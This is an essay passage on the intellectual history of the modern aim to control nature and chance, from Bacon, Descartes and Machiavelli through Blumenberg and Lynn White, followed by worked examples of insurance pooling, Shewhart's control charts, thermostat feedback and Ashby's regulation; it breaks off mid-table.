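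### Secret inventions and the maker of the labyrinth

The fellows of Salomon's House meet to decide which inventions to make public, and they all take an oath to conceal the rest. They sometimes reveal some of these secrets to the state, but they keep others from it.

Farrington's lecture *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon* takes the fellows' oath of secrecy as proof that they carefully weighed the consequences of each invention and held back whatever might harm mankind. This reading is generous, since Bacon says only that they conceal what they think fit. They may be worried about poisons, but they may also want to keep an advantage over foreigners, which is plausible because they travel the world in secret to collect other nations' discoveries. Nobody in the story checks their decisions. Still, Bacon would not have needed the oath if he had fully believed that reason and religion would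 prevent all harm.

Bacon had already written about harmful inventions in *The Wisdom of the Ancients* (1609), which explains Greek myths as allegories. He takes the craftsman Daedalus to stand for mechanical skill, brilliant but not very scrupulous. Daedalus built a device that allowed Queen Pasiphae of Crete to mate with a bull. She gave birth to the Minotaur, a monster that ate young people, so Daedalus built a labyrinth to hold it. Later he thought of using a thread to find the way out.

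In his reading of the Daedalus myth, Bacon says that religion, government and daily life owe a great deal to the mechanical arts, but so do poisoners and gunners, whose tools are crueller than the Minotaur. He finds hope in the fact that Daedalus, who built the labyrinth, also supplied the thread that led out of it. Bacon takes this to mean that the arts can cure as well as hurt, and can mostly undo their own harm. He has less faith in prohibition. King Minos, who stands for the laws against dangerous arts, hunts Daedalus, but Daedalus always finds somewhere to hide.

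The myth supports a gloomier reading at least as well. Each of Daedalus's inventions deals with trouble that an earlier one caused, and the thread could not help the people the Minotaur had already eaten. Bacon did not want inventors to avoid weapons, either. At the end of *New Atlantis*, Rawley printed a list of wonders that Bacon thought science should aim at, and it includes instruments of war and poison a few lines away from the curing of incurable diseases.

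### Descartes and the word "as"

Descartes wrote of mastering nature in the sixth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), where he explains why he decided to publish some of his physics. He had found general principles that seemed useful for life, and he thought it would be a sin to keep them to himself. He wanted to replace the speculative philosophy taught in the schools with a practical one, which would let people understand the actions of fire, water, air, the stars and all other bodies as clearly as they understand the crafts of their artisans. They could then use each of these bodies for every purpose it suited, and so make themselves *comme maîtres et possesseurs de la nature*, "as it were, masters and possessors of nature".

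John Veitch's nineteenth-century English translation leaves out the *comme*, as do many people who quote the sentence from memory. Descartes doesn't explain the word. He may have meant that God is the real master and owner of nature and that humans can only come to resemble one, or he may just have been softening a bold phrase. Either way, the word qualifies what sort of masters people would be, not how much of nature they would use, so it gives little support to the view that his aim was modest.

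Descartes's reasons for wanting this power are more modest than the phrase suggests. He mentions inventions that would let people enjoy the fruits of the earth without effort, but he cares mainly about health, which he calls the first good of this life and the foundation of all the others. He thinks the mind depends so much on the body that if there is a way to make people wiser, it will be found in medicine. In his view, doctors know almost nothing compared with what they have still to learn, and better knowledge of causes could free people from countless diseases and perhaps even the weakness of old age. At the end of the *Discourse*, he says he will spend the rest of his life looking for more reliable rules for medicine.

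In the third part of the same book, Descartes gives nearly the opposite advice. One of the rules he lived by while he was doubting everything else was to try to conquer himself rather than fortune, and to change his desires rather than the order of the world. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus had taught this some fifteen centuries earlier. Descartes may have meant the rule to be temporary, but he seems to have kept it. In 1646, less than four years before he died at fifty-three, he told his friend Pierre Chanut that instead of a way to preserve life he had found something much easier and surer, which was not to fear death.

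### Torture or wrestling?

For about three centuries, most critics of Bacon objected to his method rather than his aim. First Things' *Bacon's Program* cites the scholar Antonio Pérez-Ramos's view that hardly anyone questioned the goal of improving human life through science until the twentieth century. According to The New York Review of Books, Kant had praised Bacon for helping to put the study of nature on the right road, but Heidegger and the critical theorists of the Frankfurt School later blamed him for confusing science with technology. C. S. Lewis compared him to Faustus, who sold his soul for magical power.

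The fiercest dispute about Bacon is over his metaphors. The historian Carolyn Merchant started it with *The Death of Nature* (1980), which linked seventeenth-century science to the ecological crisis, the domination of nature and the devaluation of women. She argued that Bacon pictured nature as a woman and experiment as something like torture, used to force out her secrets. In *Secrets of Nature*, Merchant (2008) describes nature as having secrets that men could extract from her womb by art. Bacon does use some of this language. He writes of useful secrets still hidden in nature's womb, and of finding a way into her inner chambers.

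According to *Is Bacon to blame for the evils of our polluted age?*, a defence of Bacon, none of his works contains the phrase about putting nature on the rack that critics have often attributed to him. The central passage in this dispute is an aphorism in which Bacon says that nature reveals her secrets more readily under the "vexations of art" than when she goes her own way, just as a man's character shows itself better when he is in trouble. The Latin word, *vexatio*, can mean anything from annoyance to torment.

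The historian Peter Pesic replied to the charge in *Wrestling With Proteus* (1999), starting from Bacon's reading of another myth. Proteus was a sea god who knew everything but would not answer questions. Anyone who wanted an answer had to seize him and hold on while he turned into fire, water and wild animals, until he returned to his own shape. For Bacon, Proteus is matter, and the man holding him is the experimenter. It matters to the reply that Proteus is male. Pesic also sees the struggle as a heroic one that tests and purifies both sides, not the torture of a helpless victim.

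Merchant (2006), in *The scientific revolution and the death of nature*, concedes that Bacon did not use terms such as "the torture of nature", but maintains that his followers understood him in that way, with some justification. Pesic (2008), in *Proteus Rebound*, objects that she still derives the experimental method from human torture. She had stressed the torture of witches in particular, and he replies that Bacon was sceptical about witchcraft. He also denies that Bacon's successors carried on any programme of abusing nature.

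In *Francis Bacon and the ‘vexations of art’*, Merchant (2012) argues that Bacon used "vexation" in a strong, interventionist sense, though she admits that nobody may be able to say for certain what he meant. She points out that in the Latin Bible only *vexatio* will bring understanding, where some English translations have "pain", and that the alchemist Paracelsus wrote a *Book of Vexations*. Many of Bacon's translators also chose violent words, and a French version from 1800 has nature "tormented and as if tortured" by art.

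The translations are better evidence of how people read Bacon than of what he meant, since a translator in 1800 had his own ideas about science. The comparison with a man in trouble also fits hardship in general better than it fits the rack. But "annoyance" is too weak for the Proteus passage. Bacon took the story from Virgil's version, in which the questioner has to chain Proteus, and he describes an experimenter who uses force on matter and drives it to extremes. Pesic's image of a wrestling match may be too friendly as well. Elsewhere in *Novum Organum*, Bacon compares art and nature to runners in a race and says he has staked everything on art winning.

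Both scholars accept that the experimenter has to push nature out of its usual course to find out how it works, and Bacon believed this whichever translation of *vexatio* is right. But the metaphors of torture and wrestling can't settle how much control he hoped to gain this way, because a torturer or a wrestler may want only an answer.

### How much control Bacon wanted

Bacon thought people would never control some things. He says they can study the heavenly bodies but cannot act on them or change them. They can only move objects around and let nature do the rest. He expected the programme to take more than one generation. In his preface to *New Atlantis*, Rawley calls Salomon's House too vast a model to imitate in every respect, but adds that most of what the college does is within human power.

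Within those limits Bacon saw no point at which people should stop. He despised experts who declare impossible whatever their own art cannot do, because they treat their own failure as a fact about nature. In *Novum Organum* he laughs at impostors who promise longer life, slower ageing, relief from pain and changes in the weather. The list at the end of *New Atlantis* includes all four as goals. So he shared the impostors' aims and objected only that they had no means of achieving them. He also wanted to apply his method to people, and mentions tables for anger, fear, shame and politics modelled on his tables for heat.

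Bacon's phrase "all things possible" therefore describes an aim without a fixed limit, but not a belief that everything is possible. This aim goes far beyond relieving hunger and disease, a task that would have been finished once people were fed and well. The phrase supports the claim that at least one founder of modern science wanted mastery over nature as a whole. Descartes is weaker evidence for that claim, since he hedged his own phrase about mastery and cared most about medicine.

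The evidence that Bacon wanted power over chance is more mixed. He certainly wanted to take chance out of invention, but he says much less about removing it from everyday life. The fellows of Salomon's House tour the cities to forecast plagues, storms, floods, earthquakes and bad harvests, and they advise people on how to prevent or remedy the damage. Their advice reduces people's exposure to such events, and good forecasts make the events less a matter of chance, but neither stops a storm. The list of wonders goes further because it includes raising tempests, though the power to raise a storm does not necessarily include the power to stop one. In his essay on fortune, Bacon takes a position that many Greeks would have shared. He says that favour, opportunity and other people's deaths do a great deal to make a man's fortune, but that the mould of it is chiefly in his own hands.

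## Why control over chance became an aim: rival explanations

About a century before Bacon's essay on fortune, Niccolò Machiavelli attributed at least half of how people's affairs turn out to luck. He was a Florentine official who lost his post when the Medici family returned to power in 1512, and soon afterwards he wrote *The Prince*, a short book of advice for rulers. The political philosopher Leo Strauss, in *The Three Waves of Modernity*, traced the modern conquest of chance to Machiavelli. Other writers trace it to medieval theologians, the Book of Genesis or the religious wars of the seventeenth century.

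### Machiavelli's river

In chapter 25 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli reports a common opinion of his day, that God and fortune govern everything and people may as well let chance rule. He thinks it has spread because of recent, unforeseeable upheavals, and admits that he sometimes leans towards it himself. But he doesn't want to give up free will altogether. He guesses that fortune decides half of what people do and leaves them the other half, "or perhaps a little less" in one translation.

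Machiavelli compares fortune to a river in flood, which covers the plain and carries off trees and houses while everyone runs away. In dry weather, people can build embankments so that the next flood runs off through a channel or at least does less harm. Fortune likewise does most damage where nobody has prepared for it. He thought Italy, where foreign armies had been fighting since 1494, was like a plain without embankments.

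An embankment reduces people's exposure to chance, much as the hardier crop did for the farmer. It doesn't change the rainfall, and its builders need to know only roughly how high the water may rise, not the year in which the flood will come.

The rest of the chapter is gloomier. On Machiavelli's account, people can build defences against floods but not against having the wrong temperament for the times. Two rulers can act in the same way, and one succeeds while the other fails, because the times suit only one of them. A cautious man prospers as long as the times favour caution, but when they change, he can't change with them. Machiavelli's example is Pope Julius II, who rushed into everything and always won. Machiavelli thinks Julius would have been ruined if he had lived long enough to need patience.

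Machiavelli nevertheless ends by recommending boldness, arguing that fortune is a woman and a man must beat her to keep her under. The comparison is brutal, and the advice fits badly with his preceding point that boldness worked for Julius only because it suited the times.

### Lower goals, better odds

Strauss bases his interpretation on Machiavelli's line about beating fortune and on a passage dismissing writers who imagined perfect states and ignored how people actually live. Plato and Aristotle wanted the best political order, the one that does most to make people virtuous, and both thought that achieving it depended on chance. Plato's required that philosophers happen to hold power, which is unlikely. Aristotle's required suitable land and people, which no founder can supply by skill.

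On Strauss's reading, Machiavelli lowered the goal of politics to something most people already want, and claimed that a sufficiently ruthless and able founder could reshape even a corrupt people.

Suppose a virtuous republic needs four things (a wise founder, good land, decent citizens and weak neighbours), and each has an independent 1 in 2 chance of being present. The chance of getting all four is 1 in 16. If a merely stable republic needs only the founder and the citizens, its chance is 1 in 4. If the founder can also turn bad citizens into tolerable ones, success depends only on whether he appears, and the chance rises to 1 in 2. Both changes increase control by making success more reliable, but the first does so only by choosing an easier goal, without giving anyone new power.

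After this, Strauss says, politics became a technical problem. He quotes Kant's remark that even a nation of devils could set up a just state if they had sense. The new natural scientists then applied the same attitude to nature. They stopped looking for purposes in it and aimed, in Strauss's words, at "the systematic control of the natural conditions of human life".

Some evidence links Bacon to Machiavelli. Bacon praised Machiavelli for writing about what men do rather than what they ought to do. According to ISI's *Masks of Mastery*, Richard Kennington also thought that Bacon's view of the purpose of philosophy followed Machiavelli's in crucial respects. Pippin, in *Modern World of Leo Strauss*, reads Strauss as crediting the modern break mostly to Thomas Hobbes, who built on Machiavelli's groundwork.

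Chapter 25 of *The Prince* gives Strauss's argument weak support. Strauss speaks of a "guarantee" that people can solve the political problem, but Machiavelli says they control only half of their affairs, or a little less. The idea of lowered goals also fits Bacon badly, because he wanted to lengthen life and change the weather, which are harder to achieve than anything Machiavelli proposed. Strauss could answer that comfort is a lower goal than virtue, however hard it is to provide. But then lowering the goal no longer makes success more likely, which was supposed to be the reason for lowering it.

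### A God who could do anything

Many people explain modern ambitions as Christian hopes for heaven, now pursued on earth without the faith. Strauss doubted this because Plato, who had no biblical faith to lose, had already described how to end all evil on earth by purely human means. Hans Blumenberg rejected the explanation but still gave Christianity a large role. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (Blumenberg, 1983; first published in German in 1966), he argued that medieval theology left people with a problem, and that modern science and technology are part of their answer.

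Most ancient philosophers thought the order of the world included everything that was possible. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics, summarizing Blumenberg, says that for Christian thinkers from Augustine to Thomas Aquinas, God could decide whether to create the world but not what form it would take, though this oversimplifies Aquinas, who held that God could have made other things than he did. Later theologians put far more weight on God's freedom. Gillespie (1999), in *The Theological Origins of Modernity*, describes how the bishop of Paris condemned a set of Aristotelian teachings in 1277, partly out of suspicion of the Islamic philosophers whose commentaries had brought Aristotle back to Europe. The condemnation stressed God's omnipotence above his other attributes.

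The English friar William of Ockham developed this idea in the early fourteenth century. He said that God can do anything that isn't self-contradictory, and could have sent the saviour as a donkey or a rock. As a nominalist, Ockham also thought that only individual things exist and that general kinds, such as "frost" or "horse", are names people use to group them. If kinds were real and permanent, as many earlier theologians believed, people could reason from the nature of a thing to what it must do. Ockham's God doesn't have to respect any such natures, so people can only look at what he has actually made and form hypotheses about it.

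In such a world everything except God is contingent. Much of what happens is chance to people, though not to God, who wills all of it. A farmer who asks why the frost came in May can learn only that God willed it.

The official comfort was that this life matters less than the next. But Robert Wallace, Blumenberg's translator, explains that divine omnipotence made salvation just as uncertain, because people could not earn God's grace and he had already decided who would receive it. People could only find out by experiment how much security they could build for themselves in this world, "even if there is no God". Blumenberg calls this response *self-assertion* and defines it as a programme in which man decides for himself "how he is going to deal with the reality surrounding him".

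### Why Blumenberg thought it legitimate

Blumenberg's title is a reply to Karl Löwith, who had argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern belief in progress is the Christian expectation of a final fulfilment, with God removed. If Löwith is right, modern people are relying on ideas from a faith they have given up, and those ideas no longer make sense without it.

Blumenberg replied that the two ideas differ too much for one to be a version of the other. Christians expected God to end history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect improvement to come from what people do. For most of their history, Christians also feared the Last Judgment more than they hoped for it, and that fear didn't encourage long-term planning. The idea of progress has its own origins in the seventeenth century. Scientists found that they could go beyond Aristotle by cooperating over generations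 with a shared method, and writers and artists stopped treating ancient works as models that nobody could equal.

Blumenberg also offered an explanation for why modern ideas so often look religious. Christianity had taught people to ask what world history as a whole means, a question the Greeks had not asked. When philosophers such as Hegel and Marx dropped the Christian answer, they still felt obliged to provide one, so they turned a modest idea (things may get better if people work at it) into a law that history must follow. He says the modern idea "reoccupied" a position that Christianity had left empty.

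This is why he doesn't regard self-assertion as hubris. Luther had suspected that people who rely on themselves want to be God, but they may rely on themselves only because they can't count on God's help. One can extend Blumenberg's distinction from progress to control. Building dikes and developing vaccines would be self-assertion, while a promise that nothing will ever again happen by chance would reoccupy the position of divine providence. Any hubris would then lie in that promise.

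The account is harder to defend as history. Gillespie points out that Ockham thought God was reliable in practice, though he would not rule out that God might change everything tomorrow. Peasants who had never heard of Ockham had better reasons to feel insecure, including the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's population within a few years of Ockham's death. Comparison with other cultures also weakens the account. In the late eleventh century the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali argued that fire does not burn cotton by its own nature, and that God makes the cotton burn each time. His God was as free as Ockham's, but no programme for mastering nature followed in Baghdad. A defender of Blumenberg could reply that theology was only one of several conditions, but would then have to identify the others, and those might explain most of why mastering nature became an aim.

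Bacon is an awkward case because he did not propose to manage without God's help. He thought God had given humanity a right over nature and that people should take it back.

### One question, several answers

Gillespie accepts most of this story, including the importance of nominalism, but he thinks self-assertion is too narrow a description of modernity, which in his view has no single principle. He argues that medieval thought destroyed itself through its own quarrels, and that modern ideas only cleared away what was left. He lists humanism, the Reformation, empiricism and rationalism as responses to the frightening God of the nominalists. Luther and Descartes, for instance, both looked for certainty, Luther in faith and Descartes in his own thinking.

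If Blumenberg is right, the effort to secure human life by human means is central to the modern age. For Gillespie it is one response among several, so anyone who argues that modern societies as a whole seek control has to explain away the other responses. He also thinks theology's influence has lasted longer than Blumenberg does. In a passage that the Law and Religion Forum's *Classic Revisited* quotes, he says that the sciences gradually concealed modernity's theological core but that it still guides people in ways they don't notice. This claim is hard to test, because a lack of visible religious influence counts as further concealment.

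Reviewers of Gillespie's 2008 book of the same title liked his portraits of individual thinkers better than his thesis. Burrell (2008), in *Review of Michael Gillespie's The Theological Origins of Modernity*, calls the book massively erudite. But Blosser (2013), in a collection of responses titled *The Theological Origins of Modernity*, quotes a complaint from the same journal that nominalism is an "ill-defined singularity". He also reports that the philosopher Edward Feser found the defence of the book's overall thesis underdeveloped. The Gospel Coalition's *The Theological Origins of Modernity* describes the supposed drift from realism to nominalism as "somewhat tenuous". These objections also count against Blumenberg, since he relies on the same drift.

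### Genesis and the heavy plough

The historian Lynn White looked much further back, to Christianity. In *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis*, a 1967 article in *Science*, he argued that its Western form is the most human-centred religion the world has seen. In Genesis, God makes the world for people's benefit and gives them dominion over the animals. Christianity also drove out the older belief that every tree and stream has a guardian spirit, and so removed a reason to ask permission before cutting down a tree.

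White's best evidence comes from farming. By about the seventh century, some northern European peasants were using a heavy plough that cut deep, turned the soil over and needed as many as eight oxen. Few families owned eight oxen, so peasants pooled their animals and received land according to what they contributed rather than what their families needed. White also noticed that older illustrated calendars represented the months as passive figures, but by about 830 Frankish artists were showing men ploughing, chopping down trees and butchering pigs.

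The plough shows that northern Europeans were working their land harder, but it doesn't show that Genesis was the reason, since heavy clay soil explains the plough well enough. Greek Christians read the same Genesis and did not develop technology in the same way. White knew this, and said that Eastern Christians tended to see sin as ignorance and salvation as illumination, while Western Christians stressed right conduct. But this attributes the difference in technology to differences between the churches rather than to the text they share.

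Genesis also grants humans less power than White suggests. Strauss points out that the Bible gives man rule only over the creatures of the earth, and puts him in a garden "to work it and to guard it". In his history of how Jews and Christians interpreted the verse about filling and subduing the earth, Jeremy Cohen found that ancient and medieval readers seldom took it as permission to exploit nature and were more interested in what it said about having children. Bacon did read Genesis as authorizing mastery over nature, but we still need to explain why this reading became attractive in his time, after people had known the passage for some two thousand years.

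### Certainty after the religious wars

Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher, proposed an explanation that fits the timing much better. In *Cosmopolis* (1990), he contrasts two early stages of the modern age. Sixteenth-century humanists such as Montaigne were curious about particular people and places and could live with doubt. From about the 1630s, philosophers wanted universal and timeless truths that they could prove. Toulmin thinks politics caused the change. In 1610 a Catholic fanatic murdered Henri IV of France, who had tried to make peace between Catholics and Protestants, and in 1618 the Thirty Years' War began. People were killing each other over doctrines that neither side could prove, so a method that could force everyone to agree looked like a way to end the violence.

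Descartes's life fits this explanation well. He was a pupil at the Jesuit college of La Flèche when the king's heart was buried there, and he later served as a soldier in the early years of the war. By his own account, he began developing his method in a heated room in Germany, on his way back to the army. He lived close to the conflict, but that doesn't show he was trying to end it. In the *Discourse* he talks about curing diseases and says little about making peace.

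As Burrell describes it, the standard account of modernity starts with the religious wars and has thinkers inventing ways around religion so that they could study the universe more directly. This explains Bacon poorly, because he had set out much of his programme by 1605 and published the *Novum Organum* in 1620, when the Thirty Years' War was two years old and England was still at peace. Toulmin's theory also explains the wish for certainty, which is different from the wish for control. A mathematician can have beliefs that cannot turn out false without controlling anything, while Machiavelli's dike-builders wanted safety and could do without certainty.

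### Did the engineers need Bacon?

Even if we knew why philosophers wanted control, we might still know little about the people who built mills and engines. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks the philosophers mattered a great deal. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016) he calls Bacon a "cultural entrepreneur", someone who changes what many other people believe. In his account, Bacon spread the belief that studying nature should make people better off, and that scholars and craftsmen should therefore share what they know.

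Mokyr can point to institutions such as the Royal Society, whose founders in 1660 took Bacon as their inspiration, and the Society of Arts, set up in London in 1754, which offered prizes for useful inventions. He can also point to engineers such as John Smeaton, who built a model water wheel in the 1750s and changed the flow, the height of fall and the load one at a time. Smeaton found that wheels with water pouring in from above were about twice as effective as wheels that dipped into the stream. Millwrights had been building both kinds for centuries without settling which was better. Smeaton's results resemble Bacon's table of degrees, but they were based on measurements and Bacon's table was not.

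On the opposing view, practical people learned to control nature by trial and error before philosophers and scientists did. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny in the 1760s, was a weaver, and Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning frame filled the early factories, had been a barber and wigmaker. Neither machine depended on any recent scientific discovery. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that such machines appeared in Britain because high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to replace workers with equipment, a motive that requires no philosophy of nature. Some historians go further and argue that scientists learned their experimental habits from craftsmen.

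The steam engine supports both sides. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, is said to have spent about ten years getting his engine to work. But the engine relied on air pressure to push a piston into a partial vacuum, and natural philosophers had shown only a few decades earlier that air has weight and can do this. It is uncertain whether Newcomen knew of their work.

Earlier bursts of invention had died out once craftsmen had tried the obvious improvements. Mokyr's stronger point is that the Industrial Revolution continued because of a growing body of shared knowledge about why things worked. He doesn't claim that Arkwright needed Bacon, and his argument would make the Baconian programme more important to the chemical and electrical industries of the nineteenth century than to the spinning machines of the eighteenth. Lynn White's 1967 article dated the common practice of Bacon's creed to about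 1850, and somewhat earlier in chemistry. By then, more than two centuries after Bacon's death, engineers and investors had plenty of their own reasons to want control over nature, including the profits they had already made from it.

### A second creation

In *The Second Creation and the Destruction of Worlds* (17 September 2026), an essay, the sociologist Noortje Marres uses Blumenberg to explain the ambitions of technology companies. She begins with start-ups that propose to light the Earth at night with reflecting satellites, cool it by spraying particles into the atmosphere, and build nuclear-powered data centres on every continent. She notes that much of this so far exists only in brochures and on websites, and asks why the people behind it assume the world is theirs to transform.

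Marres relies on essays that Blumenberg wrote in the 1940s and 1950s, when he was trying to understand the atomic bomb. In her summary, he traced the belief that science may remake nature to Bacon's idea of experiment, and from there to medieval ideas about how God created the world. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* treats AI as a God-defying quest for limitless innovation, and Marres answers that the pope is criticizing "an emanation of his own tradition". She concludes that the present conflict over technology is really between two ideas of what it means to experiment in a contingent world, rather than between science and religion.

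This makes Christianity more responsible for modern technology than *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* does. By 1966 Blumenberg was demanding proof from anyone who called a modern idea a disguised Christian one, and he held that the modern age had inherited Christianity's questions but not its answers. By that standard, Marres would have to show that the belief in remaking the world came from theology and doesn't merely resemble the belief in a creator.

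Marres also names two simpler causes. Technology firms make ever bolder promises because they need ever more investment, and many governments have chosen to regulate them lightly. She thinks these causes are insufficient, because the power of modern technology also rests on the philosophical idea that nature is there for people to intervene in as they like. But China, where few people have ever been Christian, runs one of the world's largest programmes for making rain. Its officials may have adopted the Western idea of nature along with Western science, or their reasons may have been purely practical.

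## Probability and feedback: controlling outcomes without removing chance

Rain-making is meant to change the weather, but many of the techniques modern societies rely on most leave chance events alone and control outcomes instead, such as how much money a family can lose in a year or how warm a room gets. These techniques are a problem for the argument's second premise, that modern technology treats dependence on chance as a defect and aims to remove it in general.

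### Ten thousand houses

An insurer covers 10,000 houses. Each has a 1% chance of burning down in any year, and a fire in one doesn't affect the others. The insurer should expect 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 fires a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Although nobody knows which houses will burn, the number of fires will fall between 80 and 120 in about 95 years out of 100.

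If each house costs €200,000 to rebuild, a family without insurance loses either nothing or €200,000. If every family instead pays a premium of €2,500 a year, the insurer collects €25 million, enough to rebuild 125 houses, and it will run short in fewer than one year out of a hundred. Each family pays €500 more than its expected annual loss of €2,000, and in return it knows in advance what fire will cost.

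This works only with a lot of houses. A club of 100 families charging the same premium would collect €250,000, enough to pay for one house, but it would have two or more fires in about one year out of four. The expected number of fires grows in proportion to the number of houses, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of houses. The standard deviation is about as large as the expected number for the club, a tenth as large for 10,000 houses, and a hundredth as large for a million.

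The insurer also needs the right probability. In 1808 the British government sold a huge number of life annuities, which pay the buyer a yearly income until death. It relied on a table of death rates from the town of Northampton that showed people dying sooner than they really did. Extracts from Ian Hacking's *The Taming of Chance* in Whiki's *Hacking 1990* describe the resulting prices as disastrously low. Having many customers didn't help, because a mistaken death rate shifts the expected cost of every annuity in the same direction.

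### When one fire can burn them all

The arithmetic for the 10,000 houses assumes that they burn independently. If they all stood in one dry pine forest, where the only danger was a wildfire that destroyed everything once in a hundred years on average, each family's risk would still be 1% a year. The insurer would still lose an average of 100 houses a year, but the number in any given year would be either 0 or 10,000, and the standard deviation would rise from 10 to about 995. A fire would cost the insurer €2 billion, or 80 years of premiums, and would more likely than not come before the insurer had saved that much.

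Even a weak connection between houses does a lot of damage. If *n* is the number of houses, *p* the chance of fire and *ρ* the correlation between any two houses, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The bracket equals 1 with no correlation and about 101 with a correlation of only 0.01, which raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 100. A correlation of 0.01 means that if one house burns, the chance that some other particular house burns in the same year rises from 1% to about 2%. Signing up more families hardly helps, because the new houses share the danger.

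Insurers respond by covering houses in many regions and by buying insurance from larger companies. Both measures spread the risk over places that are unlikely to burn together, but neither protects against a disaster that strikes everywhere at once. The probability of a very large disaster is also harder to estimate. Thirty years of records on 10,000 ordinary houses would include about 3,000 fires, but thirty years of records on the forest would probably include no wildfire. So pooling works worst for the largest dangers, which are also the ones most likely to involve uncertainty in Knight's sense.

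### Hacking on the taming of chance

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking connected the growth of such calculations with a change in how people pictured the world. In *The argument*, the opening chapter of *The Taming of Chance* (1990), he describes two developments in the nineteenth century. People became less sure of determinism, the view that the past fixes exactly what happens next, while governments counted people and their habits and found a new kind of law, expressed as probabilities. *Ian Hacking on chance as worldview* (2013) quotes his claim that the more indeterminism people saw in the world, the more control they expected to have.

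In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace held that a molecule of air follows rules as strictly as a planet does, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance (Zabell, *Twenty Years After*, 2011). By the end of the century, the American philosopher C. S. Peirce was arguing that we live in a universe of chance (Hacking, *Nineteenth Century Cracks in the Concept of Determinism*, 1983). The sociologist Émile Durkheim treated the laws of society as probabilistic but as inescapable as gravity.

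Prussia had made its population list a state secret in 1733, but from the 1820s Paris and other places published printed tables of births, deaths, crimes and suicides. By 1830 readers could see that suicides followed stable patterns by month, method, sex and region. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet wrote of the "terrifying exactitude" with which crimes recurred. Some people wrongly concluded that if the yearly number of suicides is fixed, nobody is free to refrain. A steady total of about 100 fires doesn't force any particular house to burn. The total is steady because many separate events add up to it.

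The philosopher Ernst Cassirer dated determinism to 1872. He thought Laplace's earlier statement was hardly more than a metaphor, and that the physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond was the first to present determinism as a general principle, in a lecture in Leipzig that year. If Cassirer was right, people were inventing determinism just as, in Hacking's account, they were losing faith in it. Hacking answers that the French philosopher Charles Renouvier had already quoted Laplace in 1854, but he grants that the word "determinism" got its modern meaning only between about 1854 and 1872. Before that, it usually meant the idea that a person's motives determine their choices.

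The dispute over determinism matters less for control than for the history of ideas. An insurer who believes with Laplace that the cause of every fire goes back to the beginning of the world should charge the same premium as one who believes with Peirce that some fires have no complete cause, because both rely on a stable average. Hacking says that the decline of determinism made little immediate difference to anyone. In his account, people could believe in laws of chance only after they had seen regularities in tables of data on large populations. Doubting determinism therefore didn't give people more control, but Hacking does show that they could gain a great deal of control without first reducing the role of chance in the world, or even believing that it was smaller.

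### How Shewhart decided what to leave alone

Factories had a similar problem with products that were supposed to be identical. Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control for the American telephone industry, started from the fact that such products always vary. His early paper *Quality Control Charts* attributes some of the variation to humidity, temperature, wear in the machines and the condition of the workers. A manufacturer who accepts that products will vary tries to keep the variation within the range that a steady system of chance causes would produce.

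Shewhart called these ordinary influences *chance causes*. An *assignable cause* is one inspectors can find and remove, such as a cracked tool or a bad batch of wire. His control chart helps them decide when to look for one.

Suppose inspectors test 400 telephone relays a day, and over a long, steady period 4% have failed, an average of 16 a day. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 3.9. The inspectors plot each day's failures on a chart with a line at 16 and limits three standard deviations above and below it, at about 28 and 4. They do nothing if 23 relays fail on Tuesday, but look for a cause if 35 fail on Wednesday. Wide limits miss some real faults, and narrow ones make engineers look for causes that don't exist. With these limits, a process working normally will trigger a false alarm about once a year.

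Once the inspectors have removed every assignable cause, the process is in what Shewhart called a state of statistical control. *Quality Control* (1927) defines a controlled product as one whose deviations have predictable frequencies. Sixteen relays a day still fail, and nobody knows in advance which ones. To reduce that number, the factory needs a different process, such as a better machine, which may cost more than the faulty relays. Shewhart (1931) therefore called his book *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*.

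### What a thermostat does

A heating system with a timer might run for two hours every winter morning because an average morning requires that much heat. The room gets too hot on mild days and stays cold on bitter ones. A thermostat uses *feedback* instead. It keeps measuring the result of its last action and uses the error to choose the next one. With the dial at 20 °C, it turns the heating on at 19 °C and off when the room is slightly above 20 °C. Chin and colleagues divide such a loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention.

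The person who installs a thermostat doesn't have to predict what will cool the room, because the thermostat responds in the same way to an open window or snow in April. Feedback can therefore deal with uncertainty as well as risk, since it doesn't require the probabilities an insurer needs, such as how often houses burn.

It does need a heater strong enough for a blizzard, and it has to measure the temperature often enough. Chin and colleagues give the counterexample of a thermostat that measures it once a year. It also needs a sensible goal, since a thermostat set to 12 °C keeps the room at 12 °C just as reliably. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named the study of such systems *cybernetics*, warned that much more powerful machines might pursue the wrong purpose.

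Feedback can make things worse when the error is pure chance. Suppose a machine cuts metal rods slightly too long or too short, and the error in one rod has nothing to do with the error in the next. When a rod comes out 0.3 mm too long, the operator shortens the setting by 0.3 mm. The next rod then has its own random error, plus a correction for an error that was not going to recur. If he adjusts the machine this way after every rod, the variance is double what it would be if he left the machine alone, and the standard deviation is about 41% larger. Feedback works better for heating a room because a cold room stays cold until something warms it, so the last measurement is a good guide to how much heat to add.

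This is a small but real example of how more effort can reduce control. The remedy, though, is to understand better which errors persist, and Shewhart's chart is one way to do that.

### Six kinds of weather and one heater

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how much a controller could achieve at best. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a customer choosing between two heated water baths. She exposes both to the same cold draughts and cold objects for a day, then looks at their temperature records. She cannot tell from the better bath's record what happened to it. Similarly, a person in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell how hot it is outside. In both cases, the disturbances vary as much as ever, but the regulator keeps that variation from affecting the temperature it controls.

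Ashby proved that this blocking has a limit. The farmer's greenhouse, for example, faces six kinds of weather, and its heater is either off or on. Turning the heater on adds 9 °C.

| Weather | Heater off | Heater on | Farmer's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe frost | 8 °C | 17 °C | On: 17 °C |
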